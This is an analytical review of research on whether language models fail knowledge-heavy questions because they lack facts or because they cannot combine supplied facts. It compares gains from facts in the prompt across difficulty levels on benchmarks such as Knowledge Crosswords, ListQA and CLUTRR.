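When a model answers wrongly without supplied facts, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact and failed to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these causes apart in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and ran 13 models on the questions with and without thinking.

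They count a fact as stored if the model can reproduce it in something like its original setting. With thinking off, the model gets the Wikipedia passage up to just before the answer and either continues the text or answers a question about it. More than half of its gradable responses must be right in at least one of the two tasks.

They count a fact as known if the model also answers four ordinary questions about it without the passage, and is right more than half the time on each. If the fact is that Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club, two differently worded questions give the band and ask for the club, and two give the club and ask for the band.

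GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With thinking, they failed to recall 11–12%. In models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those it had not stored.

Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited.

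The gap between stored and known facts comes partly from the definitions, since a model has stored a fact if it passes one of two tests but knows it only if it passes all four. The passage, which averages about 100 words, may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues removed facts that looked easy to guess. The result holds only for large models. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Small models probably lack many of the facts needed for ListQA, while the largest ones may have stored more of them than their scores suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 may well have stored something about the two stadiums it left out.

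Supplying facts in the prompt should help in both cases. If the model lacks the fact, the prompt provides it. If the model has stored the fact but cannot recall it, the prompt either states it, so the model only has to read it, or contains related facts that make it easier to recall.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found direct evidence that related facts can help a model recall an answer. They took the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking, measured as the chance that at least one of many attempts is right. For example, without thinking, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it correctly answered Birendra when the prompt listed the first nine. Meaningless text of the same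 length did not help on this question.

Gekhman and colleagues also found that filler text can improve accuracy. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2%. The extra text seems to give the model more computation before it answers. The benefit stopped growing at around 2,000 tokens and then shrank, which fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that longer thinking adds little. The two studies are compatible because Gekhman and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared longer thinking with shorter, and note that switching it on can still help.

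Facts that a model recalls are less reliable than facts it is given. In the same experiments, 41.4% of final answers were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that gap arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

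Text that a model saw in training can also help when it reappears in the prompt. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) tested a question-answering system with Pythia, an open model whose training data are public. The system scored an F1 of 58.6% with documents chosen by a search program, 60.6% with the right document from outside Pythia's training data, and 68.3% with the right document from within it. These figures do not include a score without documents, so they do not show the full gain from adding them.

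Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran write that reasoning cannot substitute for missing knowledge. This is right if the model never stored the fact, but thinking can recover a good share of the facts it did store. Thinking had only a small effect on ListQA, which suggests that the models tested lacked many of the facts. It could also mean that thinking recovered some details of an entry but seldom all of them, which would barely change the score.

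### Errors that remain with the page in the prompt

The main objection to this view is that no model scored near 100% with the source page in its prompt. The best score was 84.7%, and Ministral 3 3B scored below 40%.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran accept this, but they call composition, the work of picking out facts and arranging them as the question asks, the "residual bottleneck" and say it matters most for small models. The results support calling it residual for large models. Without the page, Claude Opus 4.6 fell 65.4 points short of a perfect score, and adding the page recovered 50.1 of those points, or 77%. Ministral 3 3B fell 96.7 points short, and the page recovered only 35% of them. For a model that small, finding and arranging the facts is at least as large a problem as not having them.

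Some of the remaining 15.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 are probably measurement error. For 2% of the questions, no page was supplied because the web address did not match the stored copy of Wikipedia. A little under 2% of the reference answers contain errors, and the grading model is a few points stricter than people.

However, the main score ignores the order of entries, which matters in about 15% of the questions. GPT-5.4 mini named the first five jersey numbers that the Houston Rockets retired and got full marks, although only one of the five was in the right place. With thinking on and no page supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.2% on such questions when order did not count and 26.0% when it did. Missing facts can also cause ordering errors, since a model needs the dates of the ceremonies to put the jersey numbers in order.

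Supplying facts also left a gap on an older benchmark, OpenBookQA, which Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* It consists of school science questions with four options. The best models of the time scored about 50% with no facts, 55.8% with the main science fact behind each question, and 76.9% when also given a second fact that the question writer had in mind. People scored about 92%. Mihaylov and colleagues attributed the remaining gap partly to second facts that were incomplete or irrelevant, and partly to the difficulty of linking two facts even when both are right.

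## The view that combining facts is the main obstacle on hard problems

Ding and colleagues attribute the failures on hard problems to reasoning, mainly because GPT-3.5 failed over 30% of them both with and without the facts. On this view, a model can have every fact it needs and still go wrong when blanks constrain one another, because it has to test combinations of options, keep track of the blanks it has filled, and go back when a choice breaks a constraint. Several later studies test the same idea on other tasks.

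### Why linked blanks are harder

With three options per blank, a problem with one blank has 3 possible answers, a problem with two has 9, and a problem with three has 27. One of the example problems that Ding and colleagues put in their prompts has three blanks and concerns the actress Dinah Sheridan. It has five constraints:

- Sheridan married the person in blank 1.
- Sheridan had a part in the film in blank 2.
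- The person in blank 1 had a part in the same film.
- Sheridan also married the person in blank 3.
- The person in blank 3 married Jan Sterling.

A model can fill each blank here separately, so it does not have to try all 27 combinations. The options for blank 1 are Liam Neeson, Jimmy Hanley and Nancy Wilson, and only Hanley married Sheridan. The wrong options for the other two blanks are just as easy to exclude.

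Other options would make the same problem much harder. The supplied facts list two husbands of Sheridan, Hanley and John Merivale, and two of her films, *29 Acacia Avenue* and *The Railway Children*. If these were the options for blanks 1 and 2, both husbands would satisfy the marriage constraint and both films would satisfy the film constraint, leaving four possible pairs. Only the constraint that links the two blanks would identify the right pair, Hanley and *29 Acacia Avenue*. A model that started with blank 1 would have to guess or keep both husbands as candidates until it had checked the films.

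The problem about *The Human Contract* has a blank like this. All three options for the actor were in *Prom Night*, so that constraint rules nobody out. The only other constraint on the actor links the actor to the film, which is the other blank. GPT-3.5 got the actor wrong even though it had already chosen the right film.

### Chains, cycles and the number of blanks

Ding and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's scores on problems with different patterns of blanks, using chain-of-thought prompts. The model did worse than its overall average when two blanks shared a constraint or when three blanks formed a chain. It did better than average when three or more blanks formed a cycle, in which the last blank links back to the first.

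They suggest that a cycle gives the model more constraints per blank. Three blanks have two constraints among them in a chain and three in a cycle. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, since each extra constraint excludes more wrong options.

The result for chains is weaker evidence than it looks because a problem with a chain of three has at least three blanks, and models tend to get full credit less often with each extra blank, whether or not the blanks are linked. Problems with cycles also have at least three blanks, yet scores on them went up. Links between blanks can therefore make a problem easier as well as harder.

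In another test, which gives an idea of how much the links matter, Ding and colleagues made easier versions of 100 three-blank problems by filling in one or two of the answers. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores on the hard versions with the noisy passage in the prompt.

| Blanks left | Zero-shot, partial credit | Zero-shot, full credit | Verify-All, partial credit | Verify-All, full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
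| 3 | 77.7% | 51% | 81% | 54% |
| 2 | 78% | 67% | 89% | 81% |
| 1 | 76% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

With zero-shot prompts, GPT-3.5's partial credit hardly changed when it had to fill in three blanks instead of one, so it was no better at a blank when the neighbouring ones were already filled in. Full credit fell from 76% to 51% because the model had to get all three answers right.

With Verify-All, partial credit fell from 91% to 81% as the number of blanks rose. If the model had kept its 91% accuracy on every blank, and errors were independent, it would have solved about 75% of the three-blank problems, but it solved 54%. Roughly 16 points of the 37-point drop from 91% to 54% come from having more answers to get right, and the other 21 may come from the links between the blanks. These figures are rough because there were only 100 problems.

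### Family relations and the "oracle hint"

CLUTRR is a benchmark of short stories about families. Each question asks how two people are related, which the story does not state directly. If Ann is Tom's daughter and Ben is Ann's son, the model has to infer that Ben is Tom's grandson. The blank is therefore the relation in a triple instead of a person. Test questions require linking 2 to 10 relations.

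In *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*, Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras (2026) ran three small models on CLUTRR, varying the information in the prompt. The list of possible answers has 21 relations, so random guessing would score about 5%.

| In the prompt | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 7.5% | 16.1% | 13.5% |
| Oracle facts | 7.7% | 19.1% | 15.8% |
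| Story and oracle facts | 8.2% | 20.8% | 15.6% |
| Story and oracle hint | 34.2% | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| Story and facts extracted by a small model | 6.0% | 16.6% | 1.6% |

The oracle facts are the true family relations from the story, written as triples. They raised accuracy by less than five points in every model, with or without the story. The oracle hint raised it far more, but the hint names the relation that the model has to give. The larger gain therefore shows mostly that the models could copy the answer from the prompt, and Gemma 3 1B failed to do even that about two times in three.

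Kelesis and colleagues conclude from the hint that small models understand the stories but cannot consistently keep track of the relations over a long text. The hint cannot support this conclusion, because a model that copies the answer from the hint doesn't need to keep track of the relations.

Better evidence comes from a graph neural network, a small model that passes information along the links of a network. It answered 60.7% of the questions correctly from the same oracle facts, so the facts were enough to answer most of them.

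However, the comparison is not quite fair to the language models. Kelesis and colleagues trained the graph network on CLUTRR questions with 2 to 4 links, while the language models had no training on the task. The prompts also asked only for a short answer in a fixed format, which left no room to write out the chain of relations. In the triples, the second person has the stated relation to the first. This convention is unusual and the printed prompts do not explain it, so some of the errors may come from reading triples backwards.

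The experiment also shows how a small loss of facts can look like a large failure to combine them. When small models extracted the triples from the stories, they found about 71% of the true ones on average, and the graph network's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 24.9%. A chain needs every one of its facts, so if a model finds each relation independently at that rate, it has all the links in a chain of two about half the time and in a chain of four about a quarter of the time.

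### Mathematics problems with the intermediate answers supplied

The next piece of evidence comes from outside fill-in tasks. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tested whether models that can solve each step of a mathematics problem can also solve the whole. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 split each problem into steps with known answers, leaving out the final step that puts the results together. They then ran each model in four ways:

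1. on each step by itself
2. on the whole problem with no help
3. on the whole problem with the list of steps
4. on the whole problem with the list of steps and the answer to each

The models had eight attempts each time, and one correct attempt counted as success. A problem falls into the "composition gap" if the model solves every step by itself but never solves the whole problem, even with all the intermediate answers in the prompt. Across six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, 33–48% of 354 problem families (a problem together with its steps) fell into this gap. This was the most common failure for every model.

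The high percentage depends partly on how Wang and colleagues chose the problems. They kept only those that a base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B failed in all eight attempts while solving each step at least once, so one model had already shown something like a composition gap on every problem in the set. The gap was still the largest category for the other models, which were not used in the selection, but the percentages do not apply to mathematics problems in general.

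Grading errors also inflate the gap. In a review, GPT-5.5 flagged 22–29% of the failures in this category as errors in the grading program or answer format, such as a correct answer that the program could not read. Without these failures, the gap covers 24–37% of the problems.

Wang and colleagues then re-examined 18 problems that they had judged to be real failures of composition. They gave the steps and answers to the standard release of Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, and it solved 16 of the 18 at least once. The model that had failed these problems in the audit was a different one of the same size. Five of the 18 had faulty reference answers. Some other problems came with steps that left out a necessary link, so the model had to do more than combine the facts it was given.

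Some failures do seem to come from combining facts. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts, but when given both answers, it still failed the whole problem all eight times. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, given the same material, solved it in six of eight attempts.

Help in the prompt had a moderate effect. A version of Qwen3-8B with extra training on intermediate steps solved 96 of the 354 problems with no help, 123 with the steps, and 140 with the steps and their answers. Steps from a different problem lowered the number to 78, so the gain did not come just from a longer prompt. In a small trial with 10 programming problems, 6.5% of attempts passed without help, 41.2% with the steps, and 88.8% when the prompt also contained working code for the parts, so combining finished parts was seldom the obstacle there.

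A model given the relevant facts can also fail within a single step, so it matters that Wang and colleagues tested the steps separately. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) split the solutions of 3,015 calculus exercises into 26,116 single steps and supplied everything established earlier as premises. Proving a step therefore required no combining across steps, but an automatic solver and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol together proved only 29.6% of them. Each proof had to use a special language with 18 commands, which may explain part of the shortfall.

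### Filling gaps in a proof

Formal logic proofs allow a cleaner test because the prompt can contain everything the model needs to know. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) removed parts of 200 correct proofs and asked 24 models to restore them. The prompt includes the premises and the surrounding proof, and the problems use only abstract letters, so outside facts can't help. A program accepts any valid filling that lets the proof reach its goal.

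One of their examples has three premises:

- C is true, or both A and E are.
- If C, then D.
- A is true exactly when "if E, then D" is true.

The goal is to prove "if E, then D". The proof assumes E and treats the two cases of the first premise separately. The case where C is true is complete. The other case derives "if E, then D" from A and then has a gap. The model has to work out from the layout of the proof that this case must end with D, then derive D from "if E, then D" and the assumption E. The step is easy, but it requires understanding what the lines before and after the gap are for.

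On average, the gaps covered two thirds of the original proof. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of the proofs and GPT-5.2 completed 93%, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o completed 1%. The checker ignored small notation errors. GPT-4o's errors were mostly larger syntax errors, though Arkoudas and Batzoglou observed that such weaker models' proofs would usually have failed on logic too.

Models often did worse at filling gaps in a proof than at writing a whole one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% on whole proofs and 75% on gaps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think this is because a model filling gaps has to infer someone else's plan and fit into it, whereas it can choose any route when it writes its own proof. The same applies to a network of facts, where each entry has to agree with the entries around it.

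A related task hides single formulas and rule names in a proof, and sometimes whole steps. A model can work out a fully hidden step only from the rest of the proof, much like a blank whose constraints all involve other blanks. Of 300 short proofs, 85% had at least one fully hidden step, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% of them. Blanks without their own clues were therefore not a major obstacle for the strongest model on short proofs.

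The models did much worse on long proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou made a second gap-filling set of 50 proofs, with a median of 399 lines and 45 gaps. Most of the gaps are easy, and the median filling in GPT-5.4's correct answers was a single line. But GPT-5.4 completed only 51% of the proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 25%, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed none, partly because it returned no meaningful answer for about half of the proofs.

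Small errors can add up to a result like this. A model that fills each of 45 gaps correctly 98.5% of the time would complete about half of the proofs if its errors were independent. But proof length had almost no relation to whether GPT-5.4 solved a proof in the set. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suspect that the amount of missing text per gap matters more, though they have not tested this.

### Splitting a query into parts

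If combining facts is the obstacle, a program that does the combining should get more out of the same facts. Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues (2026), in *OrLog*, tested this on searches with several conditions, such as "Museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums". A search program first finds 20 candidates from Wikipedia. The simplest way to check them is to ask a language model whether each candidate meets the whole query. The OrLog system works differently:

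1. A language model splits the query into simple statements, such as "this is a museum" and "this is in Paris", and records how "and", "or" and "not" connect them.
2. For each candidate, a language model estimates the probability that each statement is true.
3. A separate program calculates the probability that the candidate meets the whole query.

For the museum query, the calculation is

p(museum) × [1 − (1 − p(Paris)) × (1 − p(Amsterdam))] × (1 − p(art museum))

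If the four estimates, in the order of the formula, are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, the result is 0.59. The program then ranks the candidates by this number.

Hoveyda and colleagues ran the methods on 1,727 queries, with and without a Wikipedia description of each candidate in the prompt. The table shows how often the top-ranked result was right with Llama 3.3 70B. The search program alone scored 18.2%.

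| Method | No description | With description | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges the whole query | 19.2% | 26.3% | 7.1 points |
| Same, with the split query in the prompt | 20.4% | 24.1% | 3.7 points |
| OrLog | 16.1% | 30.8% | 14.7 points |

OrLog gained about twice as much from the same descriptions. Showing the model the split query did not produce as large a gain, so the benefit seems to come from the model no longer having to combine the facts itself. No method could have scored above 57%, because the search program found a correct answer for only 981 of the queries.

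OrLog's advantage is smaller than its gains suggest, because it started from a lower score without descriptions. With descriptions, it led by 4.5 points. The methods also differ in more than their logic, since the plain method gives a yes or no for each candidate, while OrLog gives a probability, which makes it easier to rank two candidates that both look right. Results also varied between models. With Mistral 7B, OrLog scored 16.0% with descriptions, compared with 26.0% for the plain method.

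OrLog had a large advantage on queries with "or", because the models tended to treat "or" as "and" and rejected candidates that met only one condition. Its advantage was negligible on queries with only "and". The constraints in Knowledge Crosswords are all joined by "and", so OrLog is only weak evidence that models fail at combining constraints of that kind. OrLog also checks one candidate at a time, so it does not have to fill several linked blanks together.

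### Stronger models and overlooked facts

One reply is that this view describes weak models. GPT-4 solved most of the hard Knowledge Crosswords problems when it had the passage. On the 200 short proofs, which need no outside facts, scores rose from 1% for GPT-4o to over 90% for models released about a year and a half later. In the mathematics study, the gap was about a third of the problems for gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V3.1, the two strongest models, and nearly half for Llama 3.3 70B. None of these three is a current frontier model, and a gap that varies so much between models is hard to treat as a general limit. The long proofs are the main exception, since GPT-5.4 still failed about half of them.

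Another reply is that a model may fail because it never picked out the right fact from the supplied text. The Knowledge Crosswords results cannot rule this out. The CLUTRR experiment comes closer to doing so, because its oracle facts are clean but do not state the answer. The small models still got about four in five or more of the questions wrong, so overlooked facts are unlikely to be the whole explanation for models of that size.

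## Whether the gain from supplied facts grows or shrinks with difficulty

If models fail hard problems because they lack facts, the gain from supplied facts should grow with difficulty, since there are more failures for the facts to correct. But if they fail because they cannot combine facts, the gain should level off or shrink.

The gain is the score with supplied facts minus the score without them, and both scores usually fall as problems get harder. The gain grows with difficulty when the score without facts falls more than the score with them, and shrinks when it falls less. So a large gain on hard problems may only mean that the model did very badly on them without facts.

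The studies also define difficulty differently. Ding and colleagues varied how plausible the wrong options were and, in a separate test, the number of blanks. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran varied how many details each answer needed. Neither paper reports the gain at each level, so the gains by level below are differences between published scores, and the further calculations use the same scores.

### More plausible wrong options

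The table gives the gain in full credit at each level of Knowledge Crosswords, in percentage points.

| Model and prompt | Facts supplied | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | Noisy passage | 36.6 | 33.6 | 30.6 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | Oracle facts | 39.6 | 36.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5, Verify-All | Noisy passage | 33.8 | 29.3 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4, Verify-All | Noisy passage | 14.7 | 10.2 | 51.9 |
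| GPT-4, Staged Prompting | Noisy passage | 28.1 | 21.6 | 61.8 |

With zero-shot prompts, the noisy passage raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by six points less on hard problems than on easy ones. That difference is within the margin of error, which is about eight points either way if the sets of responses count as independent samples. But the gain also shrank with most of the other prompts. Averaged over all seven, it was 36.9 points on easy problems, 34.0 on medium ones and 29.3 on hard ones. The gain was larger on hard problems than on easy ones only with least-to-most prompting and Verify-All, by less than three points each.

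Oracle facts give the opposite result. GPT-3.5 gained 18 points more from them on hard problems than on easy ones, partly because the oracle version has no confounding facts and has the answers filled in.

The trend also depends on the scoring rule. With partial credit, which counts each blank separately, GPT-3.5's zero-shot gain from the noisy passage rose from 16.0 points on easy problems to 20.7 on hard ones. For the same responses, the gain shrinks with difficulty if a problem counts only when every blank is right.

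GPT-4's gain on hard problems was more than three times its gain on easy ones with Verify-All and more than twice with Staged Prompting, the only two prompts Ding and colleagues tested it with. To save money, they ran it on slightly fewer easy and medium problems in several conditions. Their table does not give the exact number of problems, but a slight cut could not produce a difference this large.

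The scores behind the Verify-All gains show where GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5:

| Verify-All, full credit | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, no facts | 62.3% | 83.4% | 21.1 points |
| Easy, noisy passage | 96.1% | 98.1% | 2.0 points |
| Hard, no facts | 29.8% | 38.6% | 8.8 points |
| Hard, noisy passage | 64.6% | 90.5% | 25.9 points |

The passage nearly eliminated GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on easy problems but almost tripled it on hard ones. On the hard problems, GPT-4 did not know much more than GPT-3.5 about which of several similar options was right, but it was much better at working that out from the supplied triples. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-3.5's remaining failures came from how it used the passage, whether it overlooked the right triples or failed to combine them.

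### More blanks

Ding and colleagues also ran their test with one, two and three blanks on easy problems and without facts. The table shows GPT-3.5's full-credit scores without facts and with the passage, with the gain in brackets.

| Blanks left | Hard, zero-shot | Hard, Verify-All | Easy, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% → 76% (13) | 69% → 91% (22) | 92% → 96% (4) |
| 2 | 34% → 67% (33) | 45% → 81% (36) | 73% → 94% (21) |
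| 3 | 21% → 51% (30) | 21% → 54% (33) | 64% → 95% (31) |

On hard problems, the gain rose from one blank to two and then stayed about the same. Ding and colleagues also tried plain worked examples and chain-of-thought prompts on these problems. The average gain over all four prompts was 20.5 points with one blank and 32.3 points with either two or three. On easy problems, the zero-shot gain kept growing up to three blanks.

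Much of this comes from the way errors multiply. Suppose that a model fills each blank correctly with probability *p* without facts and *q* with them, and that its errors on different blanks are independent. Its gain in full credit on a problem with *n* blanks is then

gain = qⁿ − pⁿ

With 63% accuracy per blank, a model gets three blanks right 0.63³ = 0.25 of the time. For two blanks, the formula factors into

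q² − p² = (q − p) × (q + p)

The first factor is the gain on a single blank. The gain on two blanks is therefore larger than the gain on one if the two accuracies add up to more than 100%, and smaller if they add up to less. The table applies the formula to three cases. The middle row uses GPT-3.5's zero-shot scores on hard problems with one blank, and the other two rows use invented scores.

| Accuracy per blank, without → with facts | 1 blank | 2 blanks | 3 blanks | 5 blanks |
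|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% → 60% | 30.0 | 27.0 | 18.9 | 7.5 |
| 63% → 76% | 13.0 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 15.4 |
| 60% → 98% | 38.0 | 60.0 | 72.5 | 82.6 |

As blanks are added, the gain shrinks for the model in the first row, rises and then falls for the model in the second, and keeps growing for the model in the last. Yet none of these models gets worse at filling a blank when there are others beside it. Giving credit only when every blank is correct can by itself make a strong model appear to gain more on harder problems and a weak one less.

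The formula fits the real scores only roughly. It predicts that GPT-3.5 would gain 19 points on three hard blanks, but the model gained 30. Without facts, accuracy per blank dropped slightly, from 63% with one blank to 59% with three, and 0.59³ is almost exactly the model's score of 21%. With the passage, accuracy per blank was 78% on the three-blank problems, which predicts 47% full credit, and the model scored 51%. Its errors seem to have clustered a little on the same problems.

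Filling in a blank also puts a true fact into the prompt, even in the condition that is supposed to have none. This seems to have helped on easy problems, where accuracy per blank without facts was 92% with one blank left and about 85% with two or three. With three options per blank, a model that guesses at random gets one blank right a third of the time and all three right about 4% of the time, so luck adds more to the one-blank score. A gain measured on 100 problems also has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

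The hard problems in Knowledge Crosswords have slightly fewer blanks on average than the easy ones, but this probably did not distort the comparison between levels much. By the same formula, giving the hard problems as many blanks on average as the easy ones would lower GPT-3.5's zero-shot scores by about three points both with and without the passage, so the gain would hardly change.

### More details per answer

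Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report separate scores for ListQA's simple questions, which ask only for names, and its complex ones, which also ask for details and often have more conditions. One simple question asks for the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a choreography award between 2010 and 2024 on which he was both performer and choreographer. (There are three: "The Lazy Song", "Treasure" and the "Finesse" remix.)

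The table shows F1 without supplied facts, F1 with the source page, and the gain in points. The last column is the gain on complex questions minus the gain on simple ones.

| Model | Simple | Gain | Complex | Gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.0% → 86.0% | 43.0 | 22.4% → 82.8% | 60.4 | +17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.5% → 85.0% | 49.5 | 16.9% → 79.9% | 63.0 | +13.5 |
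| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.2% → 79.8% | 44.6 | 15.1% → 70.0% | 54.9 | +10.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.0% → 83.2% | 61.2 | 7.3% → 76.6% | 69.3 | +8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.2% → 74.8% | 47.6 | 10.4% → 64.3% | 53.9 | +6.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 19.0% → 76.8% | 57.8 | 6.0% → 68.1% | 62.1 | +4.3 |
| Magistral Small 24B | 21.8% → 67.8% | 46.0 | 7.0% → 57.3% | 50.3 | +4.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 6.9% → 52.2% | 45.3 | 1.7% → 41.1% | 39.4 | −5.9 |
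| Ministral 3 3B | 5.1% → 43.7% | 38.6 | 0.5% → 28.7% | 28.2 | −10.4 |

Seven of the nine models gained more on complex questions, while the two smallest Mistral models gained more on simple ones.

Extra details lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 20.6 points without the page and 3.2 points with it. They lowered Ministral 3 3B's score by 4.6 points without the page and 15.0 with it. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that complex questions are harder for the strongest models mainly because those questions require more knowledge, while smaller models also have trouble finding and arranging the details when given the page.

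Truncated pages do not explain the reversal. The study limited how many characters of each page the open-weight models received, but Magistral Small 24B had the same limit as the two Ministral models and still gained more on complex questions.

The low scores of Ministral 3 3B and Ministral 3 8B on complex questions may partly reflect trouble with formatting nested lists. Without the page, the 3B model produced the right kind of list for 76.3% of simple questions and 2.1% of complex ones, and the 8B model for 71.0% and 8.6%. Every other model in the table did so for at least 30% of complex questions. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran do not report format scores with the page, so it is unclear how much formatting affected those answers.

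Errors also compound within an entry, because one wrong detail makes the whole entry wrong, just as one wrong blank fails a problem under full-credit scoring. A model that reads details from supplied text almost perfectly therefore loses little accuracy when an entry requires more of them.

### Floors and ceilings

Together, the two benchmarks suggest that strong models gain most on hard problems, while weak models gain less on hard problems than on easy ones, or at least no more. This pattern could arise because scores can't go above 100% or below zero.

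The 100% limit on accuracy clearly affects GPT-4's gains. With Verify-All and no facts, it solved 83.4% of easy Knowledge Crosswords problems, so it could gain at most 16.6 points from supplied facts, and it gained 14.7. On hard problems it gained 51.9 of a possible 61.4 points.

One way to allow for this is to divide the gain by the room available:

share of shortfall closed = gain / (100 − score without facts)

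The recovered share defined earlier divides by the gain from oracle facts, which nobody has published for GPT-4 on this benchmark. Dividing by the shortfall instead needs only two scores, but it assumes that a perfect score is possible.

| Model and test | Gain, easier set | Gain, harder set | Shortfall closed, easier set | Shortfall closed, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Verify-All | 14.7 | 51.9 | 89% | 85% |
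| GPT-3.5, Verify-All | 33.8 | 34.8 | 90% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ListQA | 43.0 | 60.4 | 75% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 31B, ListQA | 61.2 | 69.3 | 78% | 75% |
| Ministral 3 8B, ListQA | 45.3 | 39.4 | 49% | 40% |
| Ministral 3 3B, ListQA | 38.6 | 28.2 | 41% | 28% |

The supplied facts corrected about the same proportion of the strong models' failures on hard problems as on easy ones. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gained more points on hard problems because they had more failures there to correct. The similar proportions are what one would expect if these models mainly lacked facts.

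The decline for weaker models remains after the adjustment and becomes clearer. With Verify-All, GPT-3.5 gained about as many points from the noisy passage on hard problems as on easy ones, but the passage closed 90% of the model's shortfall on easy problems and 50% on hard ones. Even with oracle facts and zero-shot prompts, the share closed fell from 92% on easy problems to 76% on hard ones.

The lower limit of 0% affects the smallest models. Ministral 3 3B scored 5.1% on simple questions without facts, so that score could fall by at most 5.1 points on complex ones. Any larger drop in its score with facts would shrink the gain. For a model this close to zero, the gain nearly equals the score with facts, so a shrinking gain only means that the model did worse on complex questions when given the facts.

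Problems that a model always fails can also dilute an average effect. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a red herring (a misleading detail) lowered models' accuracy on a graduate economics exam by 12.6 points on average. The effect grew to 17.1 points after excluding task-model pairs in which the model had never been right in the control runs, and to 21.4 points after excluding those it had solved less than half the time. Some of that growth comes from the selection itself, because a task that a model solved by luck is more likely to stay in the sample. Similarly, when facts are supplied, problems that a model always solves without help cannot show a gain, so they lower the average gain for an easy set.

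### Gains by difficulty in other studies

The clearest evidence that the gain does not grow with difficulty comes from questions over a knowledge graph. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, asked six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 125 questions answerable from the public database Wikidata. The prompt contained 50 triples, made up of those needed to reach the answer and other true facts about nearby entities. Difficulty was measured in hops, the number of relations in the database query that produces the answer. The table gives F1 against the correct answers.

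| Hops | Questions | No facts | With triples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 1.4% | 82.3% | 80.9 points |
| 2 | 36 | 4.6% | 56.7% | 52.1 points |
| 3 | 29 | 4.4% | 31.1% | 26.8 points |
| 4 | 12 | 6.1% | 20.8% | 14.7 points |

The gain fell by more than 80% from one hop to four, although several of these models are much stronger than GPT-4. There are three reasons not to conclude that the models failed to combine facts.

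First, the prompt itself kept scores without facts close to zero at every depth, because it told the models to use only the provided facts even when it provided none. The gain is therefore nearly equal to the score with facts. When the prompt let models use their own knowledge, they scored 29.9% without any provided facts.

The supplied triples also left out more of the answers to questions with more hops. They contained the answer for 76 of the 82 questions with one or two hops, but for only 16 of the 43 with three or more. For the other 27, a model could not have found the answer in the prompt however well it combined the triples.

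All the questions with one or two hops came from one benchmark and all the deeper ones from another. Canedo points out that the results therefore cannot separate the effect of depth from other differences between the benchmarks. When the models had no triples and could use their own knowledge, they scored 23.1% on the shallower benchmark and 42.7% on the deeper one, so the questions with more hops were easier to answer from memory.

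The last difference can make the gain negative. Canedo also compared models that could use both the triples and their own knowledge with models that had only their own knowledge. The triples raised the score by 69.9 points at one hop and 23.4 at two, made no measurable difference at three, and lowered it by 12 points at four. However, the two conditions used differently worded prompts, and only four of the twelve four-hop questions had their answer in the triples.

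Hop count is a poor measure of difficulty in other tests too. In *CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about text and images, models did worse on three-hop questions than on two-hop or four-hop ones, probably because the hardest type of question, about sets of images, needs three hops.

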